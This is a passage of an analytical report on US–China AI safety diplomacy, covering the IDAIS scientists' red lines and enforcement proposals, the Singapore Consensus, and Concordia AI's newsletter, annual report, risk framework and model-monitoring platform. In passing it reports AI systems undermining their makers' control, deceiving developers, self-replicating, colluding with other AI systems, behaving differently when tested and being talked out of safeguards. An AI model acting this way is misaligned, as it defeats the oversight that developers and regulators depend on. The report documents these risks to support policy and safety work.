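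The scope of the red lines depends heavily on their qualifiers. A company that uses AI to help build its next model stays within the first line as long as people approve each step and take part. But the signatories did not define an "undue" gain in power or "substantial" help with a weapon, so two governments could endorse the same line and disagree about which cases it covers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers' announcement, omits the qualifiers and condenses the proposal to a ban on systems that can do such things as seek power or deceive their creators. The signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to turn the lines into tests. They also made no exception for governments, so the fourth line, read literally, would forbid either country's military to own a system that could carry out a damaging cyberattack by itself.

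To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that each country register large models and training runs, and that developers be responsible for showing that their systems are safe. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, with access to world markets for countries that met a common standard. They were asking a lot of two governments that were already restricting technology trade with each other.

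On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name the officials. Their enthusiasm may have been only politeness to famous visitors.

Six months later, in Venice, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the design is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers in other dangerous industries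 already do. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems that interact with each other and with users may cause harm that nobody predicted.

The Venice signatories also wanted an international body to ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of precautions. They called for new funds to research ways for one state to verify another's claims about its AI systems without learning its secrets, such as outside audits, software that logs what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Verification is probably the most useful part of the statement for two rivals, who have little reason to accept promises they can't check.

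In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reprints the recommendations and credits the Venice meeting with the first East–West consensus on regulating AI as a global public good. The Oxford signatories had used the phrase eleven months earlier. The Chinese text changed in Venice, where it used 公共产品, the standard term for a public good. The new signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Sam Bowman, who works on AI safety at Anthropic.

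At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some current AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and they gave examples. They had warned in Oxford that future AI might escape human control. In Shanghai they asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, and called for red lines that outsiders can verify. They also urged research into systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. Hinton, Yao, Russell and Fu attended, along with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. As in Beijing, the scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

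The London statement of April 2026 puts more emphasis on misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR, its signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Readers can check this forecast in April 2027. The signatories also called on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Governments may find these threats easier to discuss than loss of control because they come from third parties. Edelman, of the Brookings dialogue, said this kind of danger worried both countries.

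### Why senior scientists carry weight

Bengio, Hinton and Yao earned their reputations decades before the dialogues began, and officials in both countries know who they are. The staff of a young non-profit would have struggled on their own to get senior Chinese officials to a session on existential risk. The scientists also risk their reputations if a statement turns out to be foolish or one-sided, which gives readers who distrust the organizers some reassurance about the text.

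Yao matters especially because he makes it harder to dismiss the series as a Western project. He convened the first meeting and took part in all five. As dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, he has standing in China that no foreign organizer could have, and his Shanghai institute served as a host. He Tianxing, a younger colleague at both Tsinghua and the Shanghai institute, signed the Venice statement. But the series would lose much of its credibility in Beijing if Yao retired or fell out of favour, so it needs other Chinese scientists of similar rank.

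Gardels argues that the scientists who invented modern AI fear it most, while companies and governments are now scaling it up for profit or advantage. He thinks only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting the balance. Gardels edits Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is hardly a neutral observer. The signatories were not all disinterested either. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed in Beijing.

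I don't think their presence weakens the statements much, though. ByteDance had stayed away from the Geneva company talks a few months earlier, so Li's signature brought in a company that the other broker had failed to reach, although it did not commit ByteDance to anything.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty and facing scrutiny. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly supplies governments with evidence. But it warns that scientific bodies are not free of politics, because politicians may adopt, reinterpret or blame "independent" experts as it suits them, and some scientists bring political views to their work.

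Pugwash shows that eminent scientists can make a dialogue more credible but can't protect it from suspicion about its loyalties. Gardels credits it with helping to achieve several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Yet Guest and colleagues record that some groups ignored its ideas because they thought it too friendly to communism, and others because they thought it too hostile. The Johnson administration kept its distance because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

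### Advice on running such meetings

The report by Guest, Aird and Heide appeared on 31 October 2023, the day CHAI announced the Oxford statement. Parts of it read like a plan for the series that Heide was then helping to launch. Besides Pugwash, the three writers studied the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering and a series of workshops on AI ethics. They said they had limited experience of safety dialogues, and that the Track 2 handbooks they used mostly concern violent conflicts.

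They expected that such meetings would help participants understand the dangers better, that participants could influence their own institutions, and that the contacts might lead to formal cooperation between governments. For this they wanted participants to solve problems together rather than negotiate. Technical questions are a good place to begin because they more often have answers that both sides can recognize as right. Paul Berg, who organized Asilomar, thought that discussing practical safety methods had kept the scientists there engaged.

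Consensus statements don't fit this advice well, because people who must sign a text will negotiate over its wording. This may make IDAIS discussions less frank, but they produce statements that outsiders can read, which the Geneva company talks never did.

Another recommendation is to make sure participants understand how little influence some of them have. Otherwise, when a company does the opposite of what its researcher said at the meeting, the others may conclude that the researcher was dishonest. Many IDAIS signatories must have little influence, since they include doctoral students and professors as well as company heads. The writers also weighed how many people to replace between meetings, since new guests create more contacts but friendships deepen when the same people return. IDAIS has kept its four conveners and changed many of the other participants.

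Guest and colleagues feared that a dialogue could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce, because participants who hear how powerful AI may become might go home wanting to build it first. Their report therefore advises organizers to keep the discussion on accidents that threaten everyone and to be careful with military uses, which encourage people to think about winning. IDAIS focused on such accidents, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was set up to discuss weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seems to have avoided the harm that Guest and colleagues feared, though its participants were security experts rather than people building AI.

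### What rivals can discuss without helping each other compete

Guest and Williams assessed each possible topic for the risk of spreading know-how or revealing a country's capabilities. They found rules and institutions mostly safe to discuss, because experts can use only public information to compare how their governments regulate AI or debate whether the world needs an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

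Technical safety research is harder, because it overlaps with work on making systems more useful. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts. Guest and Williams look for research where this overlap is small, and suggest:

- how to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other, a problem that trading programs already illustrated in the 2010 "flash crash" on financial markets;
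- how to stop systems from seeking excessive power;
- how to detect when a system is behaving in an unusual and possibly dangerous way.

The first seems especially suitable for joint work, because Chinese and American systems will interact in markets and on the internet, and neither country can make those interactions safe alone.

Harmless-looking topics can also reveal sensitive information. If a researcher mentions that her company has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, the others may infer that its newest model is good enough to make the test necessary. They may infer the same from a sudden increase in precautions. Guest and Williams admit that the discussion would often be better if people could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems, and that organizers will have to give up some of that benefit.

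It is unclear whether such leaks make an AI race more dangerous. In one mathematical model that Guest and Williams cite, knowing more about rivals' progress increases the danger. In a later model, this happens only when a small lead gives a developer a much better chance of finishing first. Both models assume that developers make perfectly consistent decisions, which no company or ministry does. Guest and Williams therefore base their caution mainly on national security, where the argument is simpler, since a government that learns of a weakness in a rival's systems can exploit it.

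By this standard the Beijing statement was a sensible choice, since agreeing on red lines did not require anyone to disclose what a laboratory had built. The next stage, deciding whether a particular model has crossed the replication line, is riskier because experts need to discuss the test and perhaps the results, which are details that companies protect. The Venice signatories' interest in verification methods that preserve secrecy looks like a response to this problem, although most of these methods still need research.

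### Singapore's alternative: agree on the research

In April 2025, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI and drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The document covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks, and concentrates on the technical research needed to keep such systems under control.

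The IDAIS signatories mostly tell governments and companies what to do, while the participants in Singapore proposed topics for scientists to study. This is a smaller request, and scientists can act on much of it without a law or treaty. People whose governments would not let them endorse a demand for international audits can also support it, since almost any state can accept that more safety research would be useful.

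Having a government host on good terms with both Washington and Beijing also helped. An invitation from Singapore is easier to explain to a suspicious employer than one from an American non-profit with unnamed donors. With eleven countries present, the meeting looked less like a bilateral deal.

Ong Chen Hui, of the Singapore government agency that develops and regulates digital media, and Lam Kwok-Yan, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, were involved in both efforts. They had signed the Venice statement seven months before the Singapore conference and may have taken ideas home from Venice, but this overlap doesn't show that IDAIS prompted the conference.

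It is hard to tell whether a research agenda has worked. A laboratory that starts a project on detecting deception may be following the Consensus or may have planned the project anyway. The demand that developers spend a third of their research budget on safety at least sets a standard that a company either meets or doesn't.

### What became of the demands

That spending demand has weakened since the early statements, and IDAIS names no company or government that has adopted it. In Oxford the signatories wanted a minimum commitment from leading developers, and they repeated the figure in Beijing. In Venice they made it a target that independent research funds should "eventually" reach. The organizers' summary of the Shanghai statement doesn't include it among the three main recommendations.

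The red lines have lasted longer. The Venice signatories built their enforcement scheme on the Beijing list, and the Shanghai signatories asked for a version that outsiders could verify. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi, who all signed in Beijing, have also supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to a wider public. This shows that the idea has spread among concerned scientists, who were the most likely to accept it.

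An effect on companies is harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that tied precautions to a model's capabilities before the Venice meeting, and the Venice signatories wrote that their proposal built on such voluntary commitments. In that case, the laboratories influenced the scientists. A developer that now publishes capability thresholds may be following IDAIS, its competitors or its own earlier plans.

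The best candidate for an official text that may reflect IDAIS's work is the chair's statement from the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi opened. The statement addressed the need to keep AI under human control. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* contains the text. IDAIS scientists had presented much the same concern to senior officials in Shanghai a year earlier, but Chinese officials had heard it from many other people by then, and nothing links the chair's wording to the dialogue. On the four-level scale, IDAIS has clearly reached the second level, an agreed text, several times. There is no solid evidence that it has reached either of the higher levels.

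Critics can also object that the signatories were largely self-selected. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to help draft red lines, and organizers are unlikely to invite them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing statement, said he had found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety there, according to Silicon UK, but agreement is less remarkable in a group without sceptics.

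The organizers openly choose people who take AI safety seriously. Heide and his co-authors recommended such guests because they wanted a public record that respected experts in both countries are concerned, not a measure of what Chinese or American scientists think on average. A small, selected group can provide that record, but it can't show that Chinese scientists in general would support shutting down a profitable model. The organizers should be careful not to suggest that it does.

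The statements bind nobody, so the organizers have taken each one to people with power. The scientists met officials and company heads the day after they agreed the Beijing text, and did the same in Shanghai. Chatham House said in 2024 that the value of such exchanges would depend on whether their findings reached policymakers. So far the company heads may be the more promising audience, because they can order tests that scientists like Bengio and Yao can only recommend. Zhang Peng, for example, could have ordered a test for autonomous replication at Zhipu the week he got home.

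## Concordia AI: a Beijing organization that explains each side to the other

Concordia AI works in Beijing all year, whereas IDAIS brings its scientists together for a few days at a time. English-speaking readers get much of what they know about Chinese AI safety from Concordia's newsletter and reports. It also advises Chinese companies and officials, which gives it unusually good access but makes its independence harder to judge.

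### Brian Tse and the founding

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, described his career to the American podcaster Nathan Labenz in an October 2025 interview, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He said he started about ten years earlier at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. He then moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. He was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, adds that he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety.

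Back in Beijing, Tse worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, later an IDAIS host, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He said he founded Concordia AI "around that time", which suggests 2019 or 2020. The organization still used the name Concordia Consulting when it published its first large report in October 2023.

Tse's career gives each side a reason to trust him and a reason to doubt him. A researcher in San Francisco will recognize OpenAI and the Oxford group, but those names may make an official in Beijing wary. His connection to the Beijing Academy may reassure the official but raise doubts for the researcher.

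Kwan Yee Ng oversees the organization's international work. Before joining, she worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the recent newsletters. Concordia AI has also published a study of AI safety in Singapore. It advertised for more staff in autumn 2025. Tse's biographies list only Beijing as a base and give no headcount.

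### An "independent social enterprise"

Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise". Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup, and Carnegie Council's *Brian Tse* calls it a social enterprise. A social enterprise pursues a public purpose but may earn its income by selling services, so the term doesn't identify who pays. These biographies name no funder or client, which is normal for biographies and isn't evidence that Concordia AI is hiding anything. But this leaves unanswered the first of the three questions about a broker, which is who funds it. A published list of funders and clients, with amounts, would answer it.

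Concordia AI's clients matter as much as its donors. Tse told Labenz that Concordia AI sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies, helps AI companies write and apply safety frameworks, and runs international forums and research. If companies pay for this help, Concordia AI is grading its own customers when it publishes their safety scores. If they don't, someone else is covering the cost. Either arrangement can be honest, but readers would weigh the scores differently depending on who pays.

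An organization like this probably has few Chinese donors to choose from. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an account of Labenz's two weeks there in July 2026, describes a field with almost no equivalent of the American AI safety non-profits, which often began with a few enthusiasts and one rich patron. Universities do that work in China. Mercer points out in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) that broad figures for Chinese donations don't show how much money reaches independent researchers. Foreign grants are the obvious alternative, but Chinese law restricts them.

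Tse told Labenz that Concordia AI had much in common with FAR.AI, which had helped organize the first IDAIS meeting, but that Concordia AI also took part in setting China's national policy and standards. That role may be its most valuable feature for a Western partner, because FAR.AI can't join a Chinese standards committee. But the Chinese authorities could end that role, which gives them leverage over Concordia AI.

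### The newsletter

*AI Safety in China* is Concordia AI's English newsletter, which came out roughly every two weeks in the autumn of 2026. The October issues covered new Chinese export controls on AI, experts' drafts of AI laws and a new safety department at ByteDance. Each issue opens with a few takeaways, and the longer items separate what happened from what Concordia AI thinks it implies. Chinese names are also printed in characters, so anyone who reads Chinese can look people up and check the details. *AI Safety in China #26* introduced an expert group under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and listed his four vice-chairs with their employers, which include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

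Concordia AI's newsletter politely criticizes officials. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai called the details and timelines of China's proposed global AI organization "still vague" and said that nobody yet knew how China's action plan for AI governance would work in practice. *AI Safety in China #24* noted that an official white paper on arms control raised the danger of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The same issue reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority.

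That last item would have been easy to leave out, since it weakens the case that China shares Western fears. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* includes a similar example in its account of a meeting between Trump and Xi. It reports that Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI, and adds that the American side had not acknowledged discussing AI.

### The annual report and its figures

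Concordia AI follows events in its newsletter and reviews them in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The first edition was about 160 pages long (*New report on the state of AI safety in China*, 2023). Like the 2024 edition, it covered domestic and international governance, technical research, expert views and company practices. The fourth edition, by Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse, appeared on 14 July 2026 and covers the year to June 2026. A companion website lets readers search the underlying database of papers and research groups.

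The best-known figure in the 2026 edition is the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI counted 57 in April 2026, almost 60% more than the roughly 36 in June 2025. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* put the average at nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year. Labenz, who used the database, described a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, so April's count was not unusual.

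The 60% rise compares only two months, and researchers often release papers in bursts around conference deadlines, so it may not reflect a trend. The total also depends on what Concordia AI counts as frontier safety research, which has included making a model forget dangerous knowledge, testing whether it seeks power, and studying misuse in biology and chemistry. If the total number of Chinese AI papers also grew by 60% between those months, safety's share did not grow. Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred frontier safety papers a month, a range too wide to establish whether they publish more than researchers in China.

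The number of research groups is even easier to misread. The 2024 edition named 11 key groups that had written a substantial share of the papers, and Tse said the 2025 edition documented about 31 groups that had each published a few. Much of the difference may come from the 2025 edition's looser definition.

The results for companies are less flattering. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the past year, a count that Labenz also used in The Cognitive Revolution. This figure is generous, because a developer could qualify with one tested model among many untested ones. But it counts only what companies publish. Chinese companies must test public chatbots and give the regulator access before launch, and some may do serious work that outsiders never see. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials see setting standards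 as the government's job, and that a company would seem to overstep by publishing its own.

A separate survey gives some support to the finding about openness. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sent questions to nine AI companies for its 2026 safety grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer, but neither did two Western companies, Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral.

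### The framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the forums

In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed lab that builds its own models, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. Developers who follow the framework identify the risks, set thresholds, test the model, compare the results with the thresholds, reduce the risk and decide who is responsible. AI45Lab's *Publications* lists the framework with the technical reports that apply it.

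The first of those reports covered more than 20 models and seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. The researchers set yellow lines as an early warning before the red ones, much as the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice ten months earlier. They also attached tests to the lines.

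The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds ways to reduce the risks it measures. Its guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou introduced at WAIC in 2024. The law holds that developers should improve capability and safety at the same rate, which would trace a 45° line on a graph of one against the other. Labenz judged that Chinese developers' safety visibly lagged their capability in 2026, and found that people in the Chinese field hardly disputed it.

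Concordia AI also runs its own safety forum during WAIC, when foreign experts are already in Shanghai. In July 2026 the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. They discussed openly released models, self-improving AI and global governance. Several of them already knew each other from IDAIS or similar meetings, so the forum probably benefited the audience more than the speakers.

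Concordia staff also work on international documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, lists Ng among its contributors. Tse sat on the steering committee for the new edition of the Singapore Consensus, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Other members included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Chris Meserole. Meserole, one of the Americans behind the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, now works for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

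### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia AI began testing models regularly in 2025. The first quarterly report of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI says in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that it started the platform because developers' tests of their own models follow no common standard and nobody verifies them, while one-off tests by outsiders can't show whether things are getting better or worse.

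The platform first covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By the summer of 2026 it covered 47 models and had added manipulation. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. Both are necessary because a model is mainly dangerous when it has advanced abilities, in virology for example, and also helps people who want to misuse them. A risk index combines the two scores, so it rises when dangerous abilities grow faster than the safeguards.

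The report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, described risk trends in its title as "splitting apart". Safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control stagnated. Companies have stronger reasons to work on misuse. A chatbot that gives a stranger instructions for making a poison can cause a scandal the same day, whereas a tendency to deceive its developers may go unnoticed for months. Chinese rules add to this incentive because the tests for registering a chatbot focus on its answers.

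In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the finding from May, since safeguards can improve while capabilities improve faster. But Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so comparisons with older indices need to account for how much of the increase may come from new tests.

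Labenz found a rough outside check. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI studies how easily people can talk models out of their safeguards, and his results put the developers in the same order as the platform. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese models easier still. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Labenz adds, most of the gap between American and Chinese models would disappear. (Anthropic sponsors his podcast, though it would be strange to suspect him of inventing a ranking that two other groups published.)

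The comparison leaves out a safeguard that Chinese users would notice. Chinese regulation applies to the service, so a company may add a separate monitor to its model that cuts off bad conversations. Testing the model alone will make such a product look less safe than it is. Labenz thinks American critics pass over this too quickly. The critics can fairly reply that many Chinese developers release their models for download without the monitor.

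### How far Concordia AI can criticize

Concordia AI passes the third test, publishing what its own side would rather not read, more clearly for companies than for the government. It names the models it scores, including those that do badly, and publishes in both Chinese and English, so Chinese competitors and journalists can use the results. The state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also tests models for safety, but withholds the names behind most of its risky results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

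Labenz also treats the platform as evidence about China, since a Beijing organization can publish bad marks for Chinese models on the open internet "without apparent difficulty". This is a fair defence of Concordia AI, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. The Chinese leadership has told companies to take AI safety seriously, so reporting that they fall short is much safer than disputing an official goal.

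Concordia's criticisms of the government fit the same pattern. It calls a plan vague or points out what a white paper omits, which officials can take as helpful advice. Arguing that censorship rules have no place in an AI safety standard would be riskier. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI. Concordia sits on national standards committees, and it would be hard for a member to campaign against those requirements. Its membership doesn't mean it drafted or approved them.

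The limits show in the 2025 interview. Tse explained that regulators give a chatbot a set of questions, and that it passes only if they find at least 96% of its answers acceptable. Labenz thought that allowing 4% of answers to displease the government was surprisingly lenient for the Chinese internet. Tse replied that an early draft of the rules had required almost perfectly truthful output, and that regulators relaxed it after companies objected that this was technically impossible. When Labenz returned to how the state controls what people see and share, Tse briefly agreed that there were several layers of control and gave an example about hospitals, which may not let a chatbot write prescriptions without a human. Soon afterwards Labenz said he was choosing his own words carefully because Tse was in China. Tse's answers may all be accurate, but someone who learned about the rules only from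 them would think the rules were mostly about truth and medicine.

The Chinese authorities can forbid Concordia AI to publish, travel or meet, as they can any organization in Beijing. They may never need to, because losing a place on a committee, or the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner, would hurt Concordia AI badly enough that staff have a reason to be careful without being told.

China Media Project is right that Concordia AI is well connected. Its complaint about emphasis is harder to defend, because Concordia AI itself records some of the failures that China Media Project wants readers to remember, both in the annual report and on the platform.

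### One interpreter for most readers

People who disagree about China often rely on the same Concordia AI reports. Labenz uses its figures to argue that Americans are wrong to assume China will never care about safety. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators bend to political pressure. It takes its account of the two main agencies that enforce AI rules from Concordia AI's 2025 *State of AI Safety in China*. The report is more credible because a sceptic can use it. But if Concordia AI has misunderstood those agencies, both camps will repeat the mistake, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation.

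Selective coverage is probably a greater danger than outright error, because a wrong date or a bad translation is easy to correct, while an omission is harder to see. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, where speakers showed the logos of American and British safety groups whose work had inspired them. He searched in both languages and found no English coverage. Western researchers want news such as the opening of a safety centre at China's leading university, but they would not have known they had missed it.

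Americans depend on Concordia AI's explanations more than Chinese researchers do. Tse said that the vast majority of staff at Chinese AI companies can read English, and most of their research papers appear only in English. Labenz heard of one large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read the American safety debate every day and write a report on it. Chinese researchers can therefore check Concordia AI's account of the West for themselves, but few Americans can check or correct its account of China.

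Other interpreters provide good checks on Concordia AI's reading of policy. ChinAI translates Chinese documents, including CAICT's safety research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment published an annotated translation of Xi's speech at WAIC 2026, with 29 footnotes. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, contains first-hand observations from three contributors who attended the conference. These sources are much less help in checking Concordia AI's numbers, because a second count of papers or a second set of model tests takes months of work. A Western university could usefully recount one month of Concordia AI's database.

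### Are the two communities alike?

Tse has argued publicly that China takes AI safety seriously, including in a 2025 article for *Time*. The Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast with Tse and Ng, *The State of AI Safety in China*, made a similar case and introduced the Chinese field as much more advanced than people generally appreciated. The argument covers both researchers and the state.

Tse says Chinese and Western researchers have belonged to one community since deep learning took off around 2012. They attend the same conferences and publish in the same places. He cites a study of more than five million AI papers, which found that Americans and Chinese produced more novel and influential work together than either did alone. Labenz's 2026 reading list supports his view by pairing Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models that behave differently when tested with Western papers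 on nearly the same questions.

For the state, Tse cites a series of official acts. A major Party meeting in 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety. In early 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, next to natural disasters and biological threats. That April, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Tse argues that such statements matter more than a White House meeting would, because local officials and companies study them for instructions and the next administration won't cancel them. He does mention that Chinese companies talk less about when AI will match humans, that the Chinese public is more optimistic, and that the argument over safety is less polarized in China.

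Sceptics mostly criticize the second part. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that scientists are right to look for common ground. It objects that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, which limits what any Chinese company or scientist can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". In Beijing, for example, a chatbot can pass a safety test by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square. *China Chatbot 26*, from the same organization's newsletter, Lingua Sinica, argues that the Chinese government wants foreign scientists to believe that everyone agrees on AI safety, while it insists on its own methods at home.

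Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a different objection in *China is scared of AI* (2026). He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and social unrest than about the end of humanity. Chinese companies have less computing power, so they think the point at which AI starts to improve itself rapidly is still far away. If they are right, they have little reason to slow down, and they would like to catch up first. Chan does see limited signs that Beijing is beginning to take large-scale threats more seriously, starting with cybersecurity.

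One of Tse's examples supports Chan's argument. China's national plan for spreading AI through the economy, published in August 2025, never mentions superintelligence or human-level AI. Tse takes this as evidence that China isn't racing towards them, but it is also evidence that the planners weren't thinking much about the dangers of superintelligence. A government can be relaxed about a race because it doesn't believe superintelligence is achievable, and in that case it would stop being relaxed if it changed its mind.

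Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, says in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. She also thinks a major security incident could change China's policy on openly released models, though its conduct over COVID-19 suggests it might then withhold information about what had happened.

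The evidence that the two sides resemble each other is strong for researchers and weaker for governments, but even researchers differ in some ways. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said they didn't and asked whether Americans really did. Researchers can still run the same test for deception without sharing a view of the future, and that is enough for many joint projects.

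### Advice given and practice changed

Concordia AI has clearly connected people who needed to talk to each other. In October 2026 Tse, Ng and colleagues briefed technical staff and others at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that they also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

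The timing made that question delicate, because weeks earlier China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Tse and Ng nevertheless told Politico that they had discussed a coordinated slowdown in their meetings. They can't speak for Beijing, but they could at least tell OpenAI's staff what Chinese experts say when not talking to Americans.

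The visit had political risks on the American side too. Maxwell accuses nobody of wrongdoing, but the same article reports that the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, and that two Republican lawmakers were investigating such use. A company that invites Concordia AI to its offices may therefore have to explain the invitation later, even if the briefing was useful.

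Concordia AI has also helped produce agreed texts, the second level of result. The framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest example, though both partners are Chinese. The Singapore Consensus is more international, but Tse was one member of a large steering committee.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a good claim to the third level, changed practice, because its researchers tested models under the framework, published the results and updated them seven months later. It is uncertain how much Concordia AI contributed to this change, since Zhou was promoting the 45-degree idea a year before the framework appeared and might have ordered such tests anyway. Still, few other laboratories do this kind of testing in public, and Concordia AI helped write the procedure.

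Tse says his staff also help leading companies develop safety frameworks. Several Chinese companies had promised to publish one under the commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A year later none of the Chinese signatories had done so, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and Labenz still described the commitments as unfulfilled in the summer of 2026. Some companies may have changed their internal procedures on Concordia AI's advice, but outsiders can check only the public frameworks. ByteDance's new safety department would be evidence of Concordia AI's influence if somebody at the company said that Concordia AI had suggested it.

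The same distinction applies to the government. Sitting on a standards committee and answering officials' questions are forms of advice. They would reach the fourth level if a ministry adopted a provision that Concordia AI had proposed. Comparing a standard's drafts with its final text might reveal such a provision. Tse's example of a rule that changed after consultation is the demand that chatbots be almost perfectly truthful, and he credited the industry with that change.

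## CnAISDA: a Chinese counterpart with official backing

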